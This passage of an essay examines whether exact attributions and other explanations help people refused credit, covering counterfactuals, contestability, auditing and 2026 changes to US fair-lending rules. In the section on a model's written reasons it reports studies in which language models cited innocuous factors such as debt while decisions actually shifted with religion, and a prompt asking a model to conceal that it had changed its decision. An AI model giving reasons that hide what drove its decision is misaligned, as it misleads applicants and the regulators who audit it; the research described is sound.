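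*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared attributions with records of this kind. The attributions ranked inputs consistently on an ordinary classification task. On tests of agents, including one about airline customer service, they could indicate which kinds of behaviour generally went with failure but could not reliably find what went wrong in a particular run. Another language model checked each run's record against a list of possible faults and did identify specific problems. For example, failed runs were 2.7 times as likely to contain inconsistencies in how the agent kept track of the situation.

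A single action can also have several explanations. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, but the customer's original request explains why it chose that reservation. The researchers therefore built a system that takes a question along with the record, and tested it on questions about where a decision or a piece of information came from.

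The system identified the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model tested. At that rate, it would send an applicant to the wrong document in about one case in three. Even a correct answer describes only the visible record, not the model's internal calculation. If the policy document and the applicant's religion both appeared in the record, the system could trace the refusal to the policy even though religion had been the deciding factor. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) finds that researchers lack a consistent way to evaluate such systems across different kinds of agent behaviour, which makes the systems difficult to compare.

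### The model's own written reasons

A language model can easily write a refusal letter as well as make the decision. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to decide on a loan and write to the applicant in plain, encouraging language, with the main reasons and some practical steps. The letter could meet every requirement of clarity, but the reasons it gives may not be true.

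The same prompt tells the model that its previous decision was wrong, asks for a new one, and instructs it to write the message as though no earlier decision had existed. An applicant reading that message would not know that the model had changed its answer after someone told it to.

The most relevant evidence on lending comes from Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave seven language models up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications in pairs that were meant to differ in only one respect, such as the applicant's gender. They looked for differences that changed the decisions significantly but that the models cited as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. They found several:

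| Difference between the applications | Models affected | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher |
| Proficient in English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 points higher |
| Formal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 points higher |
| Minority instead of majority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 points higher |

In one pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused one applicant and approved another with identical finances but a different religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the refusal and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. Neither answer gave religion as a factor. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of all the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion.

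A letter based on the refusal would list debt, which the applicant did have, and would look proper. Shanklin and colleagues argue that US notices must be faithful to the model because a creditor could otherwise give an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

These effects are small, and most decisions did not change. Some of the paired applications may also have differed in unintended ways, even though the researchers discarded 42% of the candidate differences after a quality check. However, their method is conservative. When they secretly instructed a model to be biased, the method detected 85% of the biases.

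In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether each input in three financial datasets would raise, lower or not affect the prediction. On average, each model's answers matched its own estimated Shapley values between 25% and 57% of the time, while guessing would match 33% of the time. The researchers suspect that the models based their answers on the inputs' names. They asked about inputs in general rather than particular decisions, so the result is only indirect evidence about refusal letters.

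*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, and larger models succeeded more often. But one prompting method made the edits smaller and closer to what people would choose, while making them less likely to change the answer. So a lender that revised its letters based on which ones applicants found convincing could make them less accurate. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for reasons may even alter the decision. An explanation requested afterwards might therefore describe a different calculation from the one that produced the original decision.

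### Changing the facts and running the model again

A lender can check some written reasons without looking inside the model. If the letter states that card use of 45% would have led to approval, the lender can change that figure in the file and run the model again. When the model samples words at random, the lender needs to repeat the test several times.

The same approach gives exact Shapley values for facts instead of tokens. Suppose that the income makes no difference and the model states its probability of "refuse" directly, without writing an analysis first. The lender runs it on four versions of the file, using the first baseline applicant for comparison:

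| Credit history | Card use | Probability of "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 40% | 5% |
| 2 years | 40% | 10% |
| 5 years | 60% | 25% |
| 2 years | 60% | 90% |

Credit history then contributes ½ × [(10 − 5) + (90 − 25)] = 35 percentage points, and card use contributes ½ × [(25 − 5) + (90 − 10)] = 50. Together they account for the entire 85-point difference. An applicant would recognise both factors, and the lender can turn their contributions into reasons as it would with any other credit model.

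With many more facts in the file, the lender would have to estimate the values. AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 runs per applicant to do this on a loan dataset with 21 inputs. If the model writes an analysis before answering, the lender also has to estimate each probability from repeated runs, so the contributions are no longer exact.

Text has features, such as tone, that a lender may not think to vary. Both Gemma models in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues approved more applications when the tone was formal. If the applicant wrote informally and the lender kept that wording in all four versions, the explanation would show no contribution from tone, however much the informal wording had raised the probability of refusal. The contributions of history and card use would still add up to exactly 85 points.

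## What a refused person can do with an exact explanation

A refused applicant may want to understand the decision, do better next time or get the refusal reversed. An exact attribution is of limited help with each. It shows how the model treated the figures on file, but the applicant also needs to know what those figures were, what change would lead to approval and whether the refusal was a mistake.

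### Understanding the refusal

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) found that even legal experts struggled with common explanation methods when shown refused loan applications. The researchers contacted about thirty specialists in data protection law and automated decisions, received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews.

In the scenario, a bank's computer predicted each customer's risk and refused anyone with a risk score of 0.5 or higher. The participants answered as the bank's in-house legal adviser. Each of them saw a chart of how much the model's inputs mattered overall, based on SHAP values, and two of these three local explanations:

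- a chart of the SHAP values for one customer
- examples of similar customers whom the model would have approved, found by a method called DiCE
- a rule that led to the refusal and a rule that would have led to approval, found by a method called LORE

The overall chart did worst because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. Opinions of the individual SHAP chart ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". Participants wanted more information about each input, and some thought plain text would be clearer. They were evenly split on whether the chart would let a customer contest the refusal, but most found it inadequate for checking that the decision was lawful and fair.

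The counterfactual examples from DiCE helped the experts see which facts had mattered, but most of the experts doubted that an average consumer would understand them. This is surprising, because Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals intuitive and cite research in which children learn, between the ages of about five and twelve, to reason about what might have happened. The study presented the examples in a table, which may have been part of the problem.

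In two of the interviews, participants argued that an explanation should also justify the decision. The researchers had included two customers whom the bank considered high-risk, one rightly and one wrongly, but the experts wanted to know much the same things in both cases.

These problems came from missing information and confusing presentation, so exact calculation would not have solved them. But the sample was very small, most participants were academics, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their questions were leading.

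The experts could only guess what an average customer would understand. Tests with real customers would be better evidence, but State and colleagues cite a survey in which only about a fifth of explanation methods had been tested in a user study. Lay readers seem unlikely to find a SHAP chart easier than specialists did. The attribution for the applicant in the running example has only three rows, which should help, but a reader would still need to know that −40 means 40 points fewer than a particular baseline applicant.

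### Improving the next application

Recourse assumes that the refusal was right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes the aim of recourse as changing both the decision and the facts behind it, so that the lender approves the loan and the borrower repays it. Borrowing from a relative to pay off the cards would raise the applicant's score without reducing their debts.

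An attribution does not show the applicant how far to cut card use to be approved. For that, the applicant needs a counterfactual, such as "You would have been approved if your card use had been 45%."

Drawing on earlier work on recourse, Huang and Grote point out that counterfactuals show what has to be different but not how to achieve it, and that they usually treat the inputs as independent. If the applicant needs a year to pay down the cards, the credit history will be 3 years long by then, so cutting card use to 50% will be enough.

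Advice that seems reasonable can also do harm when changing one input changes another. Górski gives cancelling credit cards as an example of what a refused person could do. Suppose the applicant owes 6,000 on cards with a combined limit of 10,000 and cancels an unused card with a limit of 2,000. The share of the combined limit in use rises from 60% to 75%, and the score falls from 530 to 500.

### When a refusal is wrong

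Contestation starts from the opposite assumption, that the lender made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues define two ways in which a decision can be correct:

- A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the fact that the decision-maker cares about. For a lender, this means approving people who will repay and refusing people who won't.
- A decision is *epistemically correct* if it matches what the person's true inputs justify, given the level of risk that the decision-maker has chosen to accept.

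The lender cannot apply either definition directly, because it does not know the future or the true probabilities. It has to rely on a model and a file:

Epistemically correct decision: approve if the true probability of repayment, given the true inputs, is above the threshold

Actual decision: approve if the model's estimated probability, given the recorded inputs, is above the threshold

Suppose again that a score of 530 means even odds of repayment and that the odds double with every 20 points. The pass mark of 560 then corresponds to a 74% chance of repayment. The refusal is epistemically incorrect if 80% of people with the applicant's true figures repay, and epistemically correct if only 50% do. Whether this applicant would have repaid does not matter in either case.

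Both definitions hold lenders to their own standards. An applicant who thinks a 74% threshold is too strict is making a different objection, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside. They argue that most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, and that a lender committed to its own principles should reverse a decision that violates them.

### Errors somewhere nearby

Many scholars expect an explanation to reveal a model's mistakes when it conflicts with common sense. For example, if an applicant learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved the chance of approval, something seems to be wrong with the model. Freiesleben and colleagues agree, if the common-sense rule is correct. But they prove that the conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among cases similar to the applicant's, and that error may not affect the applicant's own case.

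They examined three methods. One was Anchors, which looks for a set of facts that nearly always produces the same decision among similar cases.

| Method | Common-sense rule | What a conflict proves if the rule is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | Very similar people should get the same decision | The model decides wrongly for the applicant or someone similar |
| LIME | Improving an input should not lower the probability of repayment | The model's probability is wrong for the applicant or someone similar, provided that LIME's formula fits well enough |
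| Anchors | Certain facts are enough to justify the opposite decision | The model decides wrongly for the applicant or someone similar, provided that the rule and the anchor overlap enough |

Suppose a model gives the applicant 530 points at 60% card use but would give only 510 at 55%. If lower card use should never reduce a score, either the 510 is too low or the 530 is too high. Neither mistake would be a reason to approve the applicant.

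Most models make errors somewhere, so finding an error in a similar case is only weak evidence that a particular refusal was wrong. The common-sense rule used to identify the error may also be wrong. For instance, a very high income can go with irregular self-employment, and so with a lower chance of repayment.

### Whether exactness makes a difference

Approximation error is not the main problem, though a lender might object that the argument applies only to methods like LIME and Anchors, which approximate a model, and not to exact attributions. The theorem already covers exact counterfactuals. Freiesleben and colleagues also note that a model's true slopes, like those in the linear formulas of a ReLU network, show only that the probability is wrong somewhere nearby.

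Shapley values may be even less useful. Freiesleben and colleagues reject one version because it relies heavily on the model's predictions for cases far from the person, and so cannot reliably detect even a nearby error. The same objection applies to any Shapley value with a distant baseline, as shown by the earlier example in which three models gave card use the same value of −40.

They expect their conclusion to hold for other explanation methods, although they have not proved this. There is good reason to agree, since an exact attribution matches the model, whereas a refusal is epistemically wrong when the model or the file does not match the facts about the applicant.

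An exact attribution can still support a challenge on legal grounds. An interventional Shapley value of −25 for the applicant's sex, for example, would prove that the model used a prohibited input. But the value can be zero even when the model uses sex. If a model deducts 25 points from every woman's score and the baseline applicant is also a woman, a female applicant's value for sex is zero.

### A wrong figure in the file

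If the credit bureau recorded card use of 60% when the true figure was 40%, as in the earlier example, correcting it changes the attribution as well as the decision:

| | Recorded card use of 60% | True card use of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 530 | 570 |
| Decision | Refusal | Approval |
| Contribution of history | −30 | −30 |
| Contribution of card use | −40 | 0 |
| Contribution of income | −10 | −10 |
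| Total | −80 | −40 |

Recalculating the attribution of the 530 from the same file would give the same numbers, so it would not reveal the mistake.

The refused person can contest this decision under a theorem by Freiesleben and colleagues, which applies when people can prove what their true inputs are and the model would decide differently given those inputs. The theorem assumes that the model decides correctly, but a lender that relies on the model can hardly dispute that assumption.

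The applicant has to discover the mistake first. Whether the letter helps depends on what it discloses besides the reason:

| What the letter contains | What the applicant is likely to conclude |
|---|---|
| "Card use" | My card use of 40% was too high |
| "Card use: −40 points" | My card use of 40% cost me 40 points |
| "Card use: −40 points compared with someone who uses 40%" | Something is wrong, because I also use 40% |
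| "Card use: 60% of your limit" | The file is wrong |

The applicant can detect the mistake here only because the baseline happens to equal their true card use. With a different baseline, they would also need to know the weight, two points per percentage point, to work back to the 60%. In practice, the attribution helps only if the applicant also learns the recorded value, which the lender can disclose without calculating an attribution.

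An exact attribution can even direct attention away from a mistake. Suppose card use really is 60%, but the lender recorded an income of 30 thousand when the applicant earns 60 thousand. The correct score is 560, just enough to pass. Yet income contributes least to the score of 530, at −10, so a letter with two reasons would leave it out.

Huang and Grote give a similar example in which a bank refuses an applicant a mortgage because its figure for her debt-to-income ratio is wrong. If the bank tells her what ratio she needed, she can see that she already meets it. But the bank might give her a different counterfactual, which would not reveal the mistake. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply confirm its records with her and rerun the model if she corrects them.

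Some mistakes in the data do not change the decision. If the applicant's true card use were 50%, the correct score would be 550 and the refusal would stand. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose "what-if" access, which would let refused people test the model on a limited number of alternative inputs they choose.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Some of the choices developers make when they train a model are arbitrary, such as which random numbers to use. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but make different predictions about particular people. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*.

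Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 40 of them would approve the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often this training process goes wrong for one person:

Probability of an epistemically incorrect decision ≥ the smaller of the share of models that approve and the share that refuse

In this case, the limit is 40%. Only one decision is correct given the applicant's figures, so either the 60 models that refuse are wrong or the 40 that approve are, which means at least 40 models are wrong.

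Disagreement on this scale is a good reason to review the refusal, but it does not mean the refusal has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. The 40% minimum applies to the training process as a whole. If refusal is correct, the wrong models are those that would approve, and the lender did not use one of them. The formula also gives the same 10% minimum whether 10 or 90 of the 100 models would approve the applicant, although the applicant has a much stronger complaint if 90 would.

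Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report predictive multiplicity to each person affected. The lender would have to choose the comparison models at random and without considering that person's data. This would be expensive, because each model would have to meet the same standards of accuracy and fairness. An exact attribution cannot replace this report, because it explains only the model the lender used.

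### Facts the model did not consider

An applicant can also accept the model's estimate and argue that it leaves out something important. Suppose the applicant has paid rent on time for ten years, but the model has no input for rent. Perhaps only 50% of people with the applicant's three figures repay, but 80% of those who also have such a rental record do. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence, and base the argument on the principle that a decision should use all the available evidence.

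In their view, this is often the closest a person can get to showing that a refusal is normatively wrong, because nobody can know in advance whether a borrower will repay. An attribution that covers every input can show that the model did not consider rent, but a plain list of inputs would show this equally well.

The lender usually has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade an employee that the fact raises the chance of repayment enough to reverse the refusal. The applicant and the employee may end up negotiating.

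Freiesleben and colleagues also present a theorem that ideal use of extra evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. This is true for a lender with a threshold of 50%, but it can fail at other thresholds. Suppose 100 people each have a 75% chance of repaying. A lender with a threshold of 74% approves them all, and 25 of those decisions are wrong. Then suppose extra evidence divides them into 50 people with an 80% chance and 50 with a 70% chance. The lender approves the first group, of whom 10 default, and refuses the second, of whom 35 would have repaid, for a total of 45 wrong decisions.

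The lender still benefits from considering the extra evidence, because a 74% threshold implies that a default costs it almost three times as much as turning away a good borrower. But considering the evidence may not reduce the number of good borrowers the lender refuses.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all three kinds of evidence. Their case is strongest for recorded figures, which people can obtain under Article 15, and for overruling evidence, because Article 22 lets people express their point of view. It is weaker for predictive multiplicity, where they rely on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and on a recital about minimising errors.

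### Counterfactuals as evidence

Huang and Grote doubt that counterfactuals are an easy way to make decisions contestable. One of their examples is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. It would help Behm to know that a better test result would have led to an interview. But Behm would also have to show that the disorder caused the poor result and was not relevant enough to the job.

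An organisation that gives a refused person only one counterfactual may also leave out the one they need, since counterfactuals that show how to get a different decision rarely support a claim of discrimination.

Checking for discrimination can also require many counterfactuals. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still have rejected a job applicant if she had been white or if she had been a man, but would have offered her an interview if she had been a white man. Testing every combination of three such characteristics, each with two possible values, takes 7 counterfactuals, and testing every combination of ten takes 1,023.

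An exact Shapley attribution can summarise these combinations. If the baseline is an otherwise identical white man, the applicant loses one interview, and the attribution assigns half of that loss to race and half to sex. This works only with a suitable baseline. If the baseline is a white woman, whom the model would also have rejected, both contributions are zero.

Huang and Grote propose letting people test several counterfactuals of their own choice. A limit on the number of tests would protect other people's data and make it harder to reconstruct the model. Since many people would not know what to test, Huang and Grote also recommend providing case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge. They acknowledge that this would be costly.

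### Justification instead of explanation

Philosophers distinguish between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. Górski argues that technical explanations describe how a system arrived at its conclusion when they should defend that conclusion. A judge must give reasons based on facts and law, but nobody expects the judge to describe which neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than report the expert's conclusion, and Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a credit score.

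A proper justification would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connect them in a logical argument. In the running example, the lender might have to explain why 60% card use makes the applicant less likely to repay this particular loan, and which lending policy it applied. The applicant could then reply that the card balance came from a single emergency and is already falling. The −40 in the attribution gives the applicant no such argument to answer.

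The weakness of this proposal is that a convincing justification can be false. A lender could defend a refusal by pointing to card use when its model had relied mainly on the applicant's address. An exact attribution would reveal this, so a trustworthy justification must still be based on an accurate explanation. Górski still sees a use for technical explanations, and suggests that a language model could draft justifications from them. Górski recognises that language models can present false information as fact, and proposes adding logical rules based on expert knowledge.

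### Evidence from 168 legal cases

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) covers the outcomes of 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people challenged algorithmic decisions in areas such as credit, employment, housing and government benefits. Stewart counted a case as successful if it led to a favourable judgment, a court order, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000.

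People succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they had full or partial access to evidence about the system, but in only 1 of the 11 in which they had no access. In that case, California reversed mass lockouts from a benefits system after a public outcry.

Stewart also rated the explanations that people had received. The "high" category included explanations with quantified contributions, such as an attribution.

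| Quality of explanation | Successes with access to evidence | Successes without access |
|---|---|---|
| High | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

(This breakdown includes 13 resolved cases without access, although the main results include only 11.)

The quality of the explanation made almost no difference to whether claims succeeded, but access to evidence apparently made a very large one. These cases cannot show that access caused the successes, however, because lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, and courts may grant access more readily when a claim already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and does not claim causation.

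Stewart's method of classifying cases adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with strong cases were more likely to meet this condition, so part of the pattern could appear even if access had no effect. Stewart was also the only coder. When Stewart recoded 50 cases two weeks later, the access classification was the same in 47, but this does not show that another person would have agreed.

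The study's proposal does not depend on these success rates. Stewart argues that people need to verify their data, compare their treatment with that of others and test the system, and that fairness requires letting them do so. Under the proposal, people would have 30 days after an unfavourable decision to request access to the version of the model that made it, and could then run up to 50 tests. In the running example, the applicant could enter 40% card use and see the score rise to 570 without learning the formula.

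Under the US credit reporting rules, an applicant refused because of a credit report can get a free copy and find that the card-use figure is wrong, so Stewart goes too far in writing that the rules provide no way to verify a decision. However, they provide no way to test whether correcting the figure would change the lender's decision.

### Explanation as a first step

One reply to these criticisms is that they set too high a standard for explanations. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to start a review. They consider a decision contestable if the person can show a serious possibility of error. By that standard, an explanation can be useful even if it does not prove the refusal wrong.

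Some critics of explanations accept part of this reply. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that an error near the applicant can be a starting point for a challenge, but they consider it a very weak signal. Stewart accepts that explanations have legitimate uses. In the study by State and colleagues, one expert who saw individual SHAP charts thought customers would at least "know where to further inquire".

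In the example of the wrong card-use figure, a letter that names card use could prompt the applicant to ask the lender for the recorded figure, send it card statements showing 40%, and ask it to run the model again.

With only three inputs, the lender could list all the recorded values in its letter. An attribution is more useful when a model has hundreds of inputs, because few people would check them all and the largest contributions are a sensible place to start. But a wrong figure can have a small contribution, as the wrongly recorded income did, so the applicant should still be able to see the whole list.

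## Whether exact explanations hold decision-makers to account

A lender is accountable for a refusal if it has to explain the refusal to someone who can check the explanation and impose consequences. An applicant who receives an attribution can rarely do either, because they have no access to the model and no power to punish the lender. A regulator or a court may be able to do both.

Critics fear that explanations create false accountability, in which a lender seems to answer for its decisions but nobody can hold it to the answer. The argument has four premises:

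- The lender chooses how to explain the refusal.
- The lender's interests oppose the applicant's.
- The applicant cannot check the lender's choice.
- A precise number invites trust.

If all four are true, a lender can pick an accurate explanation that suits it, and the applicant will probably accept it. Exact calculation would not prevent this and could make the explanation more persuasive.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) made a version of this argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for faults in a model, from adversarial ones, such as a customer contesting a refused loan. In adversarial settings, they consider local explanations produced after the fact "either trivial or harmful". Some of their legal analysis is out of date,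 since the CJEU has now recognised a right to an explanation under the GDPR, but their technical argument does not depend on whether that right exists.

### The lender's freedom to choose

Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain a model's prediction of whether one person earns more than $50,000 a year. Exact SHAP for trees assigned a large contribution to age, while an attribution based on DiCE's counterfactuals assigned the largest contribution to capital gains. Although one of the four methods was exact, it was not the only reasonable choice.

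The lender also chooses the baseline. In a small invented example with two population groups, the researchers changed the baseline from one group to everybody, and almost the whole attribution moved from one input to the other. In the running example, the leading reason also switched between history and card use when the baseline changed.

The explanation also depends on the choice of model. On diabetes patient data, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. For a typical applicant in the German credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.

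A dishonest lender could even exploit combinations of inputs that no real applicant has. Suppose that every applicant born abroad has a credit history of under 3 years, and everyone else has a longer one. The lender could impose a 40-point penalty in either of two ways:

| Applicant | Does anyone fit this description? | Penalty based on birthplace | Penalty based on history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad, short history | Yes | −40 | −40 |
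| Born in the country, long history | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Born abroad, long history | No | −40 | 0 |
| Born in the country, short history | No | 0 | −40 |

Every real applicant gets the same score under both rules. But if the baseline is someone born in the country with a long history, the exact Shapley value of birthplace is −40 under the first rule and zero under the second. A lender that wanted to penalise people born abroad could adopt the second rule, and its letters would correctly give short credit history as a reason. Inputs are rarely this closely linked, so disguising a rule this way would usually change some decisions. But Bordt and colleagues point out that developers can change how a model behaves outside the range of real cases without affecting its decisions, and that researchers have used this to manipulate explanations.

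The official US commentary limits this freedom somewhat. Under it, a lender can choose either history or card use as the leading reason for the applicant in the running example, but a baseline that put income first would be hard to defend.

### Opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues overgeneralize when they argue that a lender has no incentive to reveal how its model really works if it expects the applicant to use the explanation against it. If a lender rejects an applicant because the credit bureau recorded card use of 60% when the true figure was 40%, it loses a customer it wanted, so both sides gain from a letter that exposes the mistake.

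The interests of the lender and the applicant diverge when the true reason would embarrass the lender or make it liable, as it might if the model relied on the applicant's sex. Accountability matters most in these cases, so the premise holds in the cases on which the critics' argument depends.

Bordt and colleagues observe that people who give false explanations risk losing trust over a long relationship but not in a single exchange. An applicant may receive only one letter from a lender, but a regulator may deal with the same lender for decades. If the regulator regularly checks a sample of letters, the lender has a reason to keep them accurate.

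### Who can check the explanation

The applicant can check that −30, −40 and −10 add up to −80, but not whether the lender chose the baseline to suit itself. Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can run the model on any case to ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly, because the lender has no incentive to provide explanations that reveal discrimination. Stewart's survey of legal challenges is consistent with this advice, since success was associated with access to evidence and not with the quality of the explanation.

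They add that even an examiner with the source code and training data could not call one explanation correct, because several explanation methods are defensible. The examiner could at most check whether an explanation is consistent with the model.

This is good advice for finding discrimination, but less so for checking refusal letters. US law requires lenders to give accurate reasons, and an examiner who tested only the model would not discover that the letters were false. Once the lender has committed itself to a method, the examiner can check whether the reasons given are correct under that method. The examiner may not be able to show that history was the only defensible leading reason for a refusal. But if the lender's policy was to compare applicants with people at the pass mark, the examiner can show that card use should have come first.

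### Whether precise numbers invite trust

Bordt and colleagues warn that explanations can make people wrongly believe a decision was justified or objective, but they did not test this on anyone. The experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues gives the claim some support, because several kinds of Shapley value made reviewers more confident without reliably making them more accurate. But most of the legal experts State and colleagues interviewed thought a SHAP chart was inadequate for checking whether a refusal was lawful and fair.

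Neither study compared exact numbers with rough ones, so neither shows whether precision itself increases trust. American refusal letters usually list factors without numbers, so the lender's staff are more likely than the applicant to place false confidence in an exact attribution.

### A burden that falls on a group

"Short credit history" can be an exact and truthful reason for each refusal even if that factor mainly excludes recent immigrants. Suppose 200 people apply to the lender in the running example. All use 60% of their card limit and earn 30 thousand, so each needs at least 5 years of history to pass: 600 + 10 × 5 − 2 × 60 + 30 = 560.

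| | Recent immigrants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Number with at least 5 years of history (a score of 560 or more) | 10 | 70 |
| Approval rate | 10% | 70% |

A refused immigrant with 2 years of history gets contributions of −30, −40 and −10 when compared with the first baseline, an applicant who scores 610. Anyone else with 2 years of history gets the same contributions. Neither letter contains an error, but neither shows the 60-point difference in approval rates, which someone can find only by comparing the two groups.

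The difference alone does not show that the lender should stop using credit history. An investigator would also want to know whether a short history predicts missed payments as well for immigrants as for others, and whether another input, such as rent payments, could replace credit history while affecting immigrants less. An attribution contains no repayment data, so the investigator cannot use it to answer either question.

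Exact attributions can help with the comparison if the auditor has one for every applicant, all computed from the same baseline. Each person's contributions add up to their score minus the baseline score, so the same is true of group averages. If the immigrants average 3 years of history and the others 7, the average scores differ by 40 points, and the attributions assign all 40 to history. The auditor then knows which input to investigate.

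Groups can also receive equal results for unequal reasons. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) call this problem *procedural bias* in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications. Suppose a model deducts 2 points for each percent of the card limit a man uses and 3 points for each percent a woman uses, but gives women an extra 40 points. A man and a woman who each use 40% of their limit both lose 80 points overall. If both increase their use to 60%, he loses another 40 points and she loses another 60.

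Comparing their decisions at 40% would not reveal this, but comparing the slopes of −2 and −3 would. Popoola and Sheppard propose the following condition for fair explanations:

Distribution of explanations among people in group A with given relevant inputs = distribution of explanations among people in group B with the same relevant inputs

The condition depends on which inputs count as relevant. If history is relevant, the lender should compare immigrants only with other people with equally short histories, and that comparison does not show the 60-point gap in approval rates. If short history is itself part of the disadvantage, the auditor should examine the gap. Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanation methods that treat the model as a black box cannot certify this kind of fairness, because doing so requires assumptions about causes that cannot be settled from the data.

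### Proxies and the change to Regulation B

An input is a proxy if it stands in for a protected characteristic. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending. An exact attribution would correctly give points to "employment record" without showing that the record stood in for a protected characteristic.

For almost fifty years, US regulators could treat a rule like the one on credit history as possible discrimination even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Regulation B had referred to an "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Under this approach, often called disparate impact, a practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no legitimate business justification.

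The CFPB's 2026 amendment removed the disparate-impact test. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* quotes the agency's conclusion that the statute "does not authorize disparate-impact liability". The ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic remains. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

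The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the CFPB's amendment on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from NCLC, which represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second suit against the amendment. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the statute.

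Some states are moving the other way. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026).

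These changes affect the value of an exact attribution as evidence. It can show that a model used a protected characteristic directly, which federal law still prohibits. The immigrants in the example have a different complaint, and the CFPB would not pursue the lender over approval rates of 10% and 70% even if they got hold of the figures. They would have to rely on state law or persuade a court that the agency has misread the statute.

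### What exactness gives an auditor

Exact attributions have an advantage when somebody can check them. Suppose the lender's letters give two reasons, chosen by comparison with all applicants. The exact contributions for the applicant in our running example are −80 for history, −40 for card use and −20 for income, but the letter lists history and income, even though card use counted against the applicant more than income did.

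If the lender used a sampling method with errors of up to 15 points, it might have estimated −25 for card use and −35 for income, so the wrong letter could be an honest mistake. If the lender used an exact method, an auditor with the same model, file and baseline would calculate −40 and −20, and the lender could not blame estimation error. It would have to admit to a software fault, a mistake in writing the letter or a false reason.

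A lender can also make a sampled estimate repeatable by saving the random numbers it used. An auditor could then repeat the calculation to check that the lender had reported its estimate honestly, but would still need to find out how far the estimate was from the true value.

Recalculation can't detect every deception. In the example of the penalty for people born abroad, an auditor would confirm that history contributed −40 and birthplace zero. To detect the deception, the auditor would have to ask why the lender introduced the rule and compare results for the two groups.

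### Fixing the method in advance

A lender that commits to one method before it receives any applications can prove it by depositing a dated record with an auditor or regulator. The record would need to cover:

- the version of the model
- the baseline and the data it comes from
- the treatment of absent inputs
- the grouping of similar inputs
- the phrase that each input produces in a letter

For each refusal, the lender would then log the recorded inputs, the contributions and the step that decided the case. An auditor could select refusals at random, recalculate the contributions and compare the result with the letters.

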